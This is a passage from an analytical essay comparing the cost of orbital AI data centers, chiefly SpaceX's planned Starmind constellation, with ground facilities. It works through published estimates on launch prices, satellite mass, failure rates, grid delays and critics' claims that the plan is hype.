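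Bain may be assuming cheaper chips, since it says launching the system would cost more than the computing hardware. At 23 kilograms per kilowatt, that is true only if the hardware costs less than $13,800 per kilowatt. At that hardware price, switching to BCG's launch price raises the ratio from 1.5 to about 2.3.

BCG's estimate depends more on assuming a light satellite. Spending $30 billion to launch a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt, half of Turyshev's representative figure. At that ratio, a 100-kilowatt satellite would weigh 2 tons in total. But BCG gives a satellite of that size a radiator of about 400 square meters, which would weigh 2 tons by itself at Turyshev's 5 kilograms per square meter.

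At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, BCG's launch bill would double. GPUs make up about half of its orbital total and launches about a fifth, which leaves roughly three-tenths for building the satellites and everything else. If those costs also doubled with the mass, the total would rise by half:

0.5 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.5

BCG's ratio of 2.5 to 3 would then become 3.75 to 4.5, about the same as the 3.6 to 4.4 of Nishball and colleagues. The two estimates use different methods, but most of the difference between them comes from the satellite weight each assumes.

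### What happens when an estimate leaves things out

Futurum Group's ratio of 4.5 is so high partly because it leaves out the chips. If chips cost exactly the same in orbit and on Earth, a premium that includes them converts to a ratio without them as follows:

ratio without chips = 1 + premium ÷ (1 − chips' share of ground cost)

Excluding computing equipment from both totals raises the ratio of orbital to ground cost. In the worked example, that equipment makes up 77 percent of the ground cost. If orbit costs 25 percent more in total, near the middle of the range in Turyshev's final paper, it costs about 2.1 times as much once the equipment is excluded (1 + 0.25 ÷ 0.23). For the 2026 satellite of Nishball and colleagues, the ratio rises from 3.6 to about 12, because the remaining costs are $6.64 an hour in orbit and $0.56 on the ground.

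A cost ratio that excludes chips is useful for judging whether engineers have made the satellite cheap enough, which is how Turyshev uses it in his April paper. The ratio that includes chips is the relevant one for a customer buying computing.

Other calculations leave out the cost of the satellites, which makes orbit look cheaper than it is. Van Berkel uses Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram to estimate that launching one gigawatt would cost $2 billion. He calls this modest next to the $35 billion to $60 billion cost of building a ground data center of that size, but his estimate excludes the cost of building the satellites and filling them with chips. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch alone would cost $8 billion.

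Google's comparison of launch costs with electricity bills has the same limit. Its paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, estimates that at $300 per kilogram, launching a constellation of second-generation Starlink satellites would cost about $1,200 a year for each kilowatt of power, which is within the range of electricity bills on the ground. If the satellites last five years, that figure implies a mass of 20 kilograms per kilowatt.

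### What the forecasts need

BCG considers it realistic for launch costs to fall by 67 percent and satellite weight by half over the next five to ten years. Computing in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if the failure rate stays at 30 percent, 1.6 times as much at 20 percent, and 1.5 times as much at 10 percent. BCG's summary cites the best of these three cases, a premium of "approximately 1.5x" over the next decade.

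BCG's published shares are enough to reproduce the result roughly. The launch bill falls to about a sixth of its old level, because each kilogram costs a third as much and there are half as many of them. If construction costs fall by half along with the weight, the new total is:

0.5 + 0.2 ÷ 6 + 0.3 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.68 of today's cost

That lowers the ratio from about 2.7 today, in the middle of BCG's range, to 1.8. Savings on launch alone, including those from launching a lighter satellite, would lower it only to about 2.2. The rest of the improvement depends on the lighter satellite also being cheaper to build, which is uncertain.

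In BCG's estimate, GPUs account for half of the total cost in orbit, so even with free satellites and free launches, orbit would cost about 1.3 times as much as the ground if 30 percent of satellites fail. BCG's most aggressive scenario therefore also relies on fewer failures. In that scenario, orbit costs 1.2 times as much as the ground at a 10 percent failure rate and 1.1 times as much at 5 percent.

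Nishball and colleagues are more optimistic. In their base case, computing in orbit costs about 30 percent more than on the ground by the early 2030s and the same around 2040. They expect Starship to reduce the launch price to about $250 per kilogram, and they assume cheaper solar arrays and radiators. They also assume that investors in orbital data centers will gradually accept the same return as investors in data centers on the ground, and that from 2032 a satellite will last ten years instead of five.

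Changing the assumed interest rate and satellite life can cut the yearly cost by 45 percent without making the satellite any cheaper. At 15 percent interest over five years, each dollar spent on the satellite costs 29.8 cents a year. At 10.3 percent over ten years, it costs 16.5 cents. Most of the saving comes from the longer life, because the lower interest rate alone would only reduce the yearly cost to 26.6 cents.

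The longer life depends on robots that can maintain the satellites and replace their chips halfway through. SpaceX plans to discard its satellites instead, so this part of the forecast doesn't fit Starmind well.

Nishball and colleagues also present an "Elon Musk" case, in which computing in orbit costs nearly the same as on the ground by the early 2030s. In this case, annual additions of ground capacity peak in 2028 and then stay low for decades, and building on the ground gets more expensive. SemiAnalysis adds that the case also assumes aggressive progress on launch. The costs therefore converge partly because computing on the ground becomes more expensive, so a company could find the two equally expensive and still pay more than if construction on Earth had continued normally. Nishball and colleagues describe both of their cases as upside cases, which are more optimistic than the firm's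 regular forecasts because those count only confirmed construction plans.

Bain thinks the economics could begin to favor orbit by the mid-2030s if the launch price falls to between $50 and $100 per kilogram. It expects lighter equipment and cheaper rockets to cut launch costs per unit of computing by as much as 80 percent by 2035. An 80 percent cut would lower the cost from $13,800 per kilowatt to about $2,760. At 23 kilograms per kilowatt, that is $120 per kilogram, so even Bain's best forecast for 2035 is slightly above its $100 limit.

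### Two opposite answers at the same launch price

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, Turyshev finds that orbit costs 19 to 29 percent more than the ground, while Forethought finds that orbit can compete even with an optimistic build-out of data centers on Earth. Forethought estimates that an orbital data center costs $35 billion per gigawatt over five years, about 7 percent less than the $37.6 billion for one on the grid.

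Two changes to Forethought's inputs are enough to make orbit more expensive than the ground. One is to the allowance for failed chips, which Forethought sets at 38 percent and applies to the satellite alone. Applying 25 percent to both the satellite and its chips raises the orbital total to about $40.5 billion, 8 percent more than the ground total.

If the cost of building the satellite also rises from Forethought's implied figure to the $8,000 per kilowatt in *The $200/kg Threshold*, the orbital data center costs about $46.9 billion, or 25 percent more than one on the ground. That difference is in the middle of Turyshev's range.

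This doesn't prove that Turyshev made the same two assumptions. But it means a launch price of $100 per kilogram can't settle the question, even though most public discussion is about launch prices.

### From today's cost to parity

The next table starts with the 2026 satellite of Nishball and colleagues and replaces its inputs one at a time with more favorable ones from other estimates. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The ground cost is $11,230 a year per kilowatt plus 5 percent for spares, or about $11,800. The figure in the first row is slightly above the published one because the calculation uses yearly payments instead of monthly ones.

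| Change | Orbital cost per kilowatt-year | Orbit ÷ ground |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite of 2026, about 33 kg per kilowatt | $52,500 | 4.5 |
| Launch at $100 per kg | $34,000 | 2.9 |
| Satellite costs $8,000 per kilowatt to build | $18,400 | 1.6 |
| Investors accept 10.3 percent instead of 15 | $16,700 | 1.4 |
| Control costs fall to the level expected by the mid-2030s | $15,500 | 1.3 |
| Failures cost no more than on the ground | $12,900 | 1.1 |
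| Satellite costs $2,850 per kilowatt to build | $11,400 | 0.97 |

Cheaper launches and construction account for most of the improvement, but neither is enough alone. If launch cost $100 per kilogram but construction stayed at today's prices, computing in orbit would still cost nearly three times as much as on the ground.

By the fifth row, orbit costs 31 percent more than the ground, close to what Nishball and colleagues expect for the early 2030s and just above the range in Turyshev's final paper. The allowance for failures adds about $3,200 a year per kilowatt, compared with $1,100 for launch, because each failure wastes chips that cost far more than launching them. Free launches would reduce the premium from 31 to 22 percent, while making failures as cheap as on the ground would reduce it to 9 percent.

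Mass has a large effect too. If the satellite in the fifth row weighed 59 kilograms per kilowatt, the top of Turyshev's range, and its construction cost rose in proportion, the premium would be 56 percent. Expensive electricity on the ground changes the premium less, and a price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour still leaves a premium of 15 percent. The parity price in Turyshev's final paper therefore depends on his other inputs, probably including cheaper chips, and wouldn't hold for the expensive GPUs in this example.

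The cost of the ground building could also change the answer. Van Berkel's breakdown puts everything except computing hardware and networking at $22,000 to $38,000 per kilowatt, compared with about $12,500 in the worked example. With chips and electricity unchanged, the lower figure would reduce the premium in the fifth row to 18 percent, and the higher one would nearly eliminate it. But $38,000 is nearly twice the highest cost Nishball and colleagues expect for new sites with their own power generation.

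### The most favorable consistent case

The best case for orbit has to use assumptions that can all be true of the same satellite. For example, it can't combine the low radiation of a low orbit with the short eclipses of a high one.

Suppose SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost, $93 per kilogram, which requires every booster and ship to fly ten times. The satellites use a dawn-dusk orbit at 500 kilometers, where radiation is low. They carry no batteries for the computers, so the computers stop when the satellites are in the Earth's shadow, which is 5.4 percent of the year. The computers mostly answer text prompts, so they need little bandwidth to the ground and can stop without ruining a long calculation.

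A satellite with a radiator cool enough for Nvidia's chips could weigh about 38 kilograms per kilowatt if the rest of its structure weighs as little as the bottom of Turyshev's range. It would cost about $3,600 per kilowatt to build at $95 per kilogram, the top of the range that Forethought's figures imply. This case also assumes that the satellite lasts five years, investors accept a 10.3 percent return, and control costs have fallen to $690 a year per kilowatt.

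If 1 percent of satellites fail each year and 3 percent of the GPUs on the others do, the combined losses of 4 percent a year raise the cost of each unit of computing by about 10 percent, according to Turyshev's lifetime formula. The 3 percent rate assumes that GPUs in orbit do as well as the best on Earth, where 3 to 6 percent a year have a failure that needs a technician, according to Nishball and colleagues.

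The yearly cost per working kilowatt is then:

[($32,160 + $3,530 + $3,610) × 0.2658 + $690] × 1.103 ÷ 0.946 ≈ $13,000

The three amounts in parentheses are the costs of computing equipment, launch and construction. Even in this case, the total is about 10 percent more than the $11,800 for an ordinary ground data center at a good site on the grid. But it is about 5 percent less than the roughly $13,700, including spares, that a ground data center costs where power and buildings are scarce.

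If the satellite weighed only 19 kilograms per kilowatt, at the same price per kilogram, the cost of computing in orbit would come within 1 percent of the cost in the ordinary ground data center. Turyshev's range for existing or plausible technology starts at 34 kilograms per kilowatt, so a satellite that light would need a design closer to the combined panels of Gaalema and colleagues.

Cheaper chips would help orbital computing more where ground capacity is scarce. Nishball and colleagues expect operators to use small, efficient chips in orbit, like the ones Tesla makes for its cars, rather than Nvidia's largest GPUs. If SpaceX could make its own chips at half the price per kilowatt and use them both in orbit and on the ground, orbit would cost about 13 percent less than a ground data center with scarce power and buildings. It would still cost about 10 percent more than a data center on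 an ordinary site, because the satellite's extra costs would remain and the savings on electricity and buildings would be small.

Orbit's 5 percent advantage over scarce sites is fragile. If investors demanded a 15 percent return, orbit with ordinary chips would cost about 6 percent more than those sites. Chips also earn nothing while they wait for a rocket. Turyshev's August paper allows half a year for resupply, and at 10.3 percent, interest on the chips over that time adds about $430 a year per kilowatt. That would use up most of the advantage.

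Musk predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute "within 2 to 3 years", as van Berkel quotes him. For that to come true by October 2028, SpaceX would have to fly Starship routinely with both stages reused and build its satellites for less than half the price per kilogram that *The $200/kg Threshold* assumes. It would also need evidence that the satellites' chips fail as rarely as the best ones on Earth, and the satellites won't start flying before 2027.

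## Whether faster access to power justifies a higher price

A company that waits four years for a grid connection earns nothing from its data center in that time. If satellites could start operating years earlier, customers might reasonably pay more for them. This argument can hold even if computing in orbit costs more, but only if putting computers in orbit is faster than the quickest way of adding them on the ground.

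### What a year of waiting costs

In December 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt per year. At that rate, opening a 400-megawatt data center six months early would bring in an extra $2 billion or more.

Newkirk and colleagues include this value in the cost of power. Their November 2026 study compares four ways to supply an AI data center in the continental United States: a grid connection, an on-site gas plant with diesel backup, and solar panels with batteries, using either alternating or direct current. At each of 4,317 locations, every design has to run the same 100,000 GPUs at full load at least 99 percent of the time. To the usual costs they add the value of the computing lost before the power arrives:

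speed-adjusted cost = (construction + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They value lost computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the rental price of an Nvidia H100. Eight of these GPUs and their supporting equipment draw 7.3 kilowatts on average, so a kilowatt-hour that the computers don't use costs:

8 × $2.40 ÷ 7.3 ≈ $2.63

That is about 30 times the price of the electricity. For 100,000 GPUs, a year's delay costs $2.1 billion.

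The study assumes that solar power takes two years to build, gas about four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending on the state. On energy cost alone, the grid is usually cheapest. When the cost of delay is included, solar with direct current is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in 15 percent. If gas plants take only three years, solar is cheapest in 55 percent, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent. A much lower rental price would not change which source is cheapest in most places. At the median location, solar is cheaper than the grid as long as a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61.

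However, the formula counts all the rent as lost, as if the company had already bought the GPUs and they were sitting idle. A company that waits to buy its chips until the power is ready loses only the profit it would have made from that rent.

### How much delay would pay for orbit

Whether faster access to power justifies a higher price depends mainly on how much revenue each kilowatt of computing brings in. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) cites contracts worth $9,700 to $25,000 a year per kilowatt. Microsoft pays the cloud company IREN the lowest rate, while IREN's competitor Nebius reports $20,000 to $25,000 for four recent deals.

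Computing capacity available at short notice costs far more than ordinary capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, expect SpaceX to keep selling ground-based computing at three to five months' notice for $30,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt per year. At an ordinary rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the same kilowatt would earn about $12,000 a year. In their simulation, a leading AI company could earn more than $100,000 a year by selling its models' output from that kilowatt.

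In the earlier worked example, a ground data center costs about $11,800 a year per kilowatt, including spares. A 25 percent premium, in the middle of the range in Turyshev's final paper, adds $2,950 a year, or $14,750 over a satellite's five-year life. Suppose a kilowatt earns $20,000 a year. The ground data center then makes a profit of $8,200 a year, so orbit's head start has to be:

$14,750 ÷ $8,200 ≈ 1.8 years, or 22 months

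This comparison covers the same five years in orbit and on the ground, and assumes that the ground operator doesn't buy chips until it has power. At a premium of 150 percent, the low end of BCG's estimate for today, computing in orbit costs $29,500 a year. That is more than it earns, so no delay in getting power on the ground could justify the premium.

| Yearly revenue per kilowatt | Delay that pays for a 25% premium | Delay that pays for a 150% premium |
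|---|---|---|
| $12,000 (rent at $3 per GPU-hour) | none | none |
| $20,000 (lower Nebius figure) | 22 months | none |
| $25,000 (higher Nebius figure) | 13 months | none |
| $50,000 (SpaceX's top price at short notice) | 5 months | 28 months |
| $100,000 (simulated revenue from AI models) | 2 months | 12 months |

"None" means that orbit would lose money however long the wait on Earth.

Some customers pay prices near the bottom of this table. According to Combined Cycle Journal's *Built megawatts are setting the pace for AI*, Google agreed to pay SpaceX up to $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the $10.91 that Nishball and colleagues estimate for a satellite built in 2026. If the GPUs are comparable, the price Google agreed to pay for computing on the ground would cover the cost of computing on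 such a satellite.

But prices like that may not last for a satellite's whole life. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that SpaceX's customers can cancel with 90 days' notice. If a kilowatt earns $50,000 a year for two years, then $12,000 a year for the next three as competitors add capacity, it earns $136,000 in total. At a 150 percent premium, that kilowatt costs $147,500 in orbit, and the satellite's owner will have paid nearly all of it before the price falls.

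The Carnegie Endowment puts the cost of delay much lower. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or about $5,000 per kilowatt. At that rate, the 25 percent premium would be worth paying only to avoid a delay of about three years or more, and the 150 percent premium only to avoid one of nearly 18 years or more. The estimate is probably lower because a delayed data center still earns most of its revenue later. Whether a company loses the revenue or postpones it depends on how quickly its competitors take the customers.

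### Queues and local opposition

Data centers can wait many years for grid power. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) reports that a British developer has land and planning permission for an AI campus in Harlow but has been quoted a date of 2037 for its next tranche of power. An industry representative told a parliamentary committee that most operators wait three to eight years. In the United States, the wait can reach seven years in some regions, and the property firm JLL puts the average in the main data center markets at more than four years.

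Long queues for grid connections partly reflect speculation. Britain's queue for large electricity users grew by 460 percent in six months, to 96 gigawatts, and about 140 data centers account for roughly half of it. The government suspects that many applicants are reserving places for projects they may never build. The regulator is considering fees and deadlines that would remove these applicants, so the queue may be shorter by the time anyone can launch data centers into orbit in large numbers.

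Local opposition is harder to fix with administrative reform. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. In October, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on data centers, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

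Such votes make a data center with no neighbors more valuable, but so far they have mostly changed where companies build. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is in Mississippi. The state let the plant's turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, as temporary equipment.

### Ways around the grid

Companies that can't wait for the grid are already building their own power plants. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for equipment for these plants, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. It projects that about 3 gigawatts of US computing will run on its own power by the end of 2026. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) predicts that by 2028,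 more than half of the data center capacity added each year will run on its own power.

Manufacturers have sold out of large turbines until after 2030, so developers are buying smaller machines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each to run 1.4 gigawatts of computing. Fuel cells are another option, and make electricity from gas without burning it. Rabobank's *The sprint* lists their delivery time as 90 days, compared with three to seven years for the largest turbines. Newkirk and colleagues model neither engines nor fuel cells, so their study leaves out some of the fastest options.

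Using gas engines instead of the grid adds a modest cost relative to revenue. Modo Energy compares an illustrative $125 per megawatt-hour for power from gas engines with $66 for grid power, a difference equal to 2 to 6 percent of revenue. Orbit's 25 percent premium would equal 12 to 30 percent of the same revenue.

Solar panels and batteries are slower to build and cost more. Their cost depends mostly on the longest cloudy spell, since the batteries have to last through it. Newkirk and colleagues find that the power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a site in western Colorado and 61 cents at one in a foggy part of northern California, even though the two get nearly the same average sunshine. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, it costs 27 cents. S&P Global (2026) also finds gas cheaper than solar with batteries, and warns that a system sized for average weather can't fully power a data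 center through several cloudy days.

The next table puts these options into the worked example, which assumes grid power at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Source of power | Time to build or connect | Extra cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2.5–5 years | none |
| Gas engines or fuel cells | from about 90 days for fuel cells, plus permits and pipelines | about 5% (engines) |
| Solar and batteries, West Texas | 2 years | about 15% |
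| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | not yet available | 19–29% |

Permits and pipelines can delay access to power. The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico applied to run gas turbines, received more than 7,000 public comments, withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells. In August, the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings. The gas pipeline's August deadline also passed before regulators had approved a route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

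The cost of building a power plant can also be much higher than Modo's figures. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer Crusoe spends $19.2 billion per gigawatt on data centers with gas plants, excluding chips, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building. Spread over 15 years at 10.3 percent interest, the difference is about $1,100 to $1,400 a year per kilowatt. That would add 9 to 12 percent to the yearly cost in the worked example, before subtracting what the developer saves on grid electricity. A competitor's site that used grid power reached one gigawatt first, in March 2026, when Stargate had a fifth as much capacity.

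A company can also build where it can connect to the grid sooner, in the United States or abroad. Newkirk and colleagues find that the grid is still the best choice in Maine, which has the shortest waits in the country, and in East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years. The Carnegie Endowment finds that countries where data centers get power quickly offer much better returns than those where projects wait for permits and grid connections. A foreign site doesn't require a launch, though it may involve political risk and export rules.

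### Orbit's fastest rival

SpaceX itself builds ground data centers faster than anyone else. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the company's first Colossus site took 122 days to build and used 300 megawatts. A newer building nicknamed "MiniHard", on a site with no existing structure, was on course to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after its walls started going up in March 2026.

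An orbital data center of the same size would take far longer. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt and 100 tons per flight, matching MiniHard would take 180 to 200 flights of Starship, which has flown only 15 times. On SpaceX's October earnings call, Musk predicted weekly flights in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). At two flights a week, all full of Starmind satellites, the launches would take nearly two years. But Starship also has to carry Starlink satellites and NASA's missions.

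The satellites don't exist yet either, and the first is planned for late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. Building the roughly 6,700 satellites needed for one gigawatt would take two to three years at the rate SpaceX launched Starlinks in 2025. BCG notes that no operator has fully built the capacity to mass-produce such satellites. The FCC's license doesn't require quick deployment, since SpaceX has until 2040 to launch the full million, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

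In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030, after many setbacks. SpaceX then has 18 ships, each flying every six days, and launches about 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031. Forethought compares that with forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030. In its fast scenario, which would require Starship to improve very quickly, Starship becomes rapidly reusable by 2027 and SpaceX has at least 48 ships by early 2028.

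A small satellite can reach orbit before a large project in Harlow gets its electricity. Space Daily makes the same comparison and calls it real but uneven, because a small demonstration can't replace a 100-megawatt campus. For a customer who needs hundreds of megawatts before 2030, building in orbit will almost certainly take longer than using gas engines in Texas.

### If chips are the bottleneck

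The case for speed also depends on having chips that would otherwise sit idle for lack of power. Musk told investors in October that power, cooling and other infrastructure limit the growth of AI more than chips do. But in 2027 SpaceX plans to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling and only about 10 gigawatts of computing. If it succeeds, about half of the new power capacity will have no chips to run, and chips will be SpaceX's bottleneck.

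In August, Musk gave a similar target for power and cooling and said SpaceX expected to receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). He also said that SpaceX will use Starmind's computer on the ground (Bavto, 2026), so every unit it launches could have been installed in Memphis instead.

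When chips are scarce, high prices for computing are an argument against orbit. A chip that earns $50,000 a year per kilowatt loses $25,000 per kilowatt if it sits idle for six months until a satellite and a rocket are ready. That loss is two and a half times the satellite's $9,900 budget. The owner would do better to install its chips where they can start running soonest and a technician can reach them.

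The case for orbit would be stronger if ground construction reached a limit while chip production kept growing. Holbrook and colleagues expect the US grid to run out of spare capacity in 2028 and estimate that the data center industry will be short 288,000 construction workers in 2027. Forethought doesn't consider energy a fundamental limit, because turbine makers can expand and companies can pay more to combine gas, solar panels and batteries. It thinks chip production may become the limit by the time Starship is ready to launch data centers in large numbers.

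If ground power ran short in the 2030s, satellites could provide capacity that nobody could build on Earth at any reasonable price. Their value would come from adding to total capacity rather than from being available sooner. SpaceX would still have to launch gigawatts a year for this to matter, and its plans for 2027 suggest that it doesn't expect to reach the limit of ground power soon.

### Buyers with other reasons to pay

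Some customers might pay extra even if orbit were neither cheaper nor faster. BCG expects orbital data centers to win 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year, even though it expects them to remain more expensive. It names three kinds of work for them: AI tasks that can tolerate delay, processing data that must not pass through another country, and processing data that satellites collect.

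Most of the potential market for orbital computing is in tasks that can tolerate delay, such as translating documents in bulk or generating video. BCG estimates that these tasks will make up 40 to 45 percent of the whole market by 2030. Tolerance for delay makes orbit acceptable for this work, but it doesn't give customers a reason to pay more, since they could send the same work to a cheap data center in a distant country. BCG's forecast is therefore hard to reconcile with its own cost estimates unless computing in orbit becomes as cheap as computing on Earth or data centers on Earth run out of room to expand.

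Governments have a stronger reason to pay more. A country could send health or tax records straight from its own ground station to a satellite and back, so they never cross a foreign network. NSDPI describes a similar advantage for national security work, which could run on computers physically separate from those on the ground. Forethought adds that it may be harder to steal data from a satellite.

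However, under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. A European government that wants to keep its data away from American authorities would therefore gain little by renting a US-registered Starmind satellite. It would need one registered at home or in a country it trusts, and a data center on its own soil would usually do the same job for less. The best customers are probably governments that lack suitable sites or want a backup that could survive an attack on their territory, and they would need far fewer than a million satellites.

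## The charge that the plan is hype

Some critics think that SpaceX will never build Starmind at anything like the size it has announced, so comparing prices misses the point. One of the bluntest is the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), who published *Elon Musk's Space Data Centers Are A Bunch Of Bullshit* on his own site five days after the FCC's decision. He writes that the launch of a million data centers "isn't actually happening", though he allows that SpaceX may try to launch a few someday "to maintain the facade".

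Much of the piece is invective, but it also makes claims about engineering, cost, Musk's motives, his record and the press. Only the claims about engineering and cost can be checked against published cost estimates.

### Launches, repairs and a $600 billion bill

Bode calls launching server farms "preposterously expensive". He is right at today's prices, since computing in orbit costs 1.5 to more than 4 times as much as on the ground in the full estimates for 2026. But he doesn't discuss how that premium might fall. The same forecasters expect it to shrink to between zero and 80 percent during the 2030s, mainly because of cheaper rockets and lighter satellites.

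He considers maintenance even harder than launch, because the satellites would need constant, dangerous repairs and new graphics cards. This objection applies less to Starmind, because Musk plans to replace whole satellites instead of repairing them. Failures would still be expensive because of dead chips and early replacements.

Bode quotes a replacement cost of $600 billion a year from Emerald Book's *1 Million Data Centers in Space* (2026), which compares it with the $300 billion to $350 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together invest each year. If a million satellites last five years each, SpaceX has to replace 200,000 a year, so $600 billion allows $3 million per satellite. That is probably too low, because the computing equipment alone would cost $4.8 million per satellite at the ground prices used earlier.

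However, a ground operator also has to replace old computers. Replacing 150 gigawatts of computing equipment on Earth every five years would cost about $970 billion a year at the same prices. The $600 billion figure is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon pay for 150 gigawatts of AI computing from a single company, but it doesn't show that computing costs more in orbit than on Earth.

Bode also mentions radiation and extreme temperatures. Both make the satellite heavier and more expensive, but neither makes it impossible. Critics sometimes overstate these problems. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* says interruptions at Meta's training cluster came every few minutes, when they came about every three hours. But the article is right that engineers know very little about how large computing systems would behave in orbit.

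### The share price and the press

Bode thinks the FCC's announcement was really about Musk's reputation and the value of his companies. He says that SpaceX's valuation depends partly on the idea that Musk will dominate AI and robotics, and that Musk will merge Tesla with SpaceX in 2027 to support that idea. Heer (2026), in *The Emperor’s Million Orbiting Satellites*, connects such a merger to Musk's Tesla pay package, which he can collect in full only if Tesla reaches a value of $8.5 trillion. Heer also quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who says Musk and FCC Chairman Carr are counting on gullible investors to keep SpaceX's stock up.

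SpaceX has a financial incentive to promote orbital computing. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* puts the company's market value at roughly $1.8 trillion and says orbital computing underpins part of it. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) notes that SpaceX relied on the idea when it sold shares to the public. But a company that sincerely believed in orbital computing would also promote it to investors, so the incentive can't show whether SpaceX believes in the plan.

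SpaceX's motive would remain unclear even if it launched satellites. At Nishball and colleagues' 2026 prices, a 150-kilowatt satellite with its computers would cost about $20 million. One percent of SpaceX's market value would pay for about 900 of them. The company could therefore launch hundreds at a loss and still gain overall if the launches supported its share price.

Bode argues that Musk's promises are unreliable, citing Tesla's humanoid robot, its automated driving, the Boring Company's tunnels and the chatbot Grok. He makes an exception for rocket launches and Starlink, although he sees problems there too. That exception weakens his argument, because Starmind depends far more on rockets and mass-produced satellites than on robots or tunnels.

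Bode's criticism of the press is partly fair. He complains that most outlets repeated the announcement in their headlines and left any doubts for later paragraphs. Heer cites CNBC, which quoted Becker in the twelfth of fifteen paragraphs. *Pigs in Spaaaace!* (2025) made the complaint before the license was granted. It accused journalists of inflating the AI bubble by repeating what executives say, and singled out a Scientific American article on orbital data centers.

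That article, Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*, has a friendly headline, but it ends by describing the field as mostly an idea, a few small prototypes and "a stack of ambitious slide decks", so a reader who finished it would have been well informed. The Starmind headlines saying that the FCC had authorized a million satellites were accurate, as Heer concedes, but they made it easy to confuse permission with a construction schedule.

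### Where "100 times" comes from

Google has its own orbital project, but Amanda Peterson Corio, its global head of data center energy, said this autumn that computing facilities in orbit could be up to 100 times as expensive as those on the ground. The Information's *Google Energy Chief* first reported the remark and quotes her advice to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial".

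Neither The Information nor TechRadar reports how the figure was reached or whether it includes chips. Investors took it as the full cost. According to TechRadar, the short seller Jim Chanos, who profits when share prices fall, converted it to $5 trillion per gigawatt. The investment site TIKR started from SpaceX's statement that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year, and calculated that payback could take a century in orbit.

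A full cost of 100 times the cost on the ground is far outside the published range for mass-produced satellites. A ground data center costs about $44,900 per kilowatt with its chips, so an orbital one would have to cost about $4.5 million per kilowatt. The chips would account for only about $32,000 of that, so the satellite and its launch would have to cost more than 40 times what even Nishball and colleagues estimate for 2026.

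The figure makes more sense for a prototype. Starcloud's 60-kilogram test satellite carries a single 0.7-kilowatt H100. At SpaceX's shared-flight price of $7,000 per kilogram, launching a satellite like that costs $420,000, or $600,000 per kilowatt, which is 13 times the cost per kilowatt of a complete ground data center. Adding the cost of designing and building a single satellite could easily raise the ratio to 100. Corio may have had something like this in mind, and her words "up to" suggest an upper limit.

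Google's first prototype is similarly small. It launched on 1 October with four of the company's TPU chips and about one kilowatt of solar power, enough to run one chip at a time for roughly 20 minutes, according to TechRadar. It has since run Google's Gemma 4 model and sent down a haiku. Travis Beals, who leads the project, said on launch day that he didn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years. Corio's remark is therefore compatible with Google's decision to pay for an experiment that it doesn't expect to save money soon.

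Corio's job is to find power on the ground, which may make her favor solutions there. But her employer, Google, would gain from optimism about SpaceX, because its parent company, Alphabet, owned 6.11 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025. A stake of that size would now be worth about $110 billion. Corio said that the United States has enough power, and that the real obstacles are permits and grid connection studies. Supporters of orbital computing want to escape those obstacles, so she partly agrees with them about the problem.

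### Patel's argument about this decade

Dylan Patel, who leads the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a more detailed argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March. He thinks orbital data centers will eventually make sense, but "not this decade". His claim is about when they become worthwhile, so a few money-losing satellites in 2027 wouldn't refute it.

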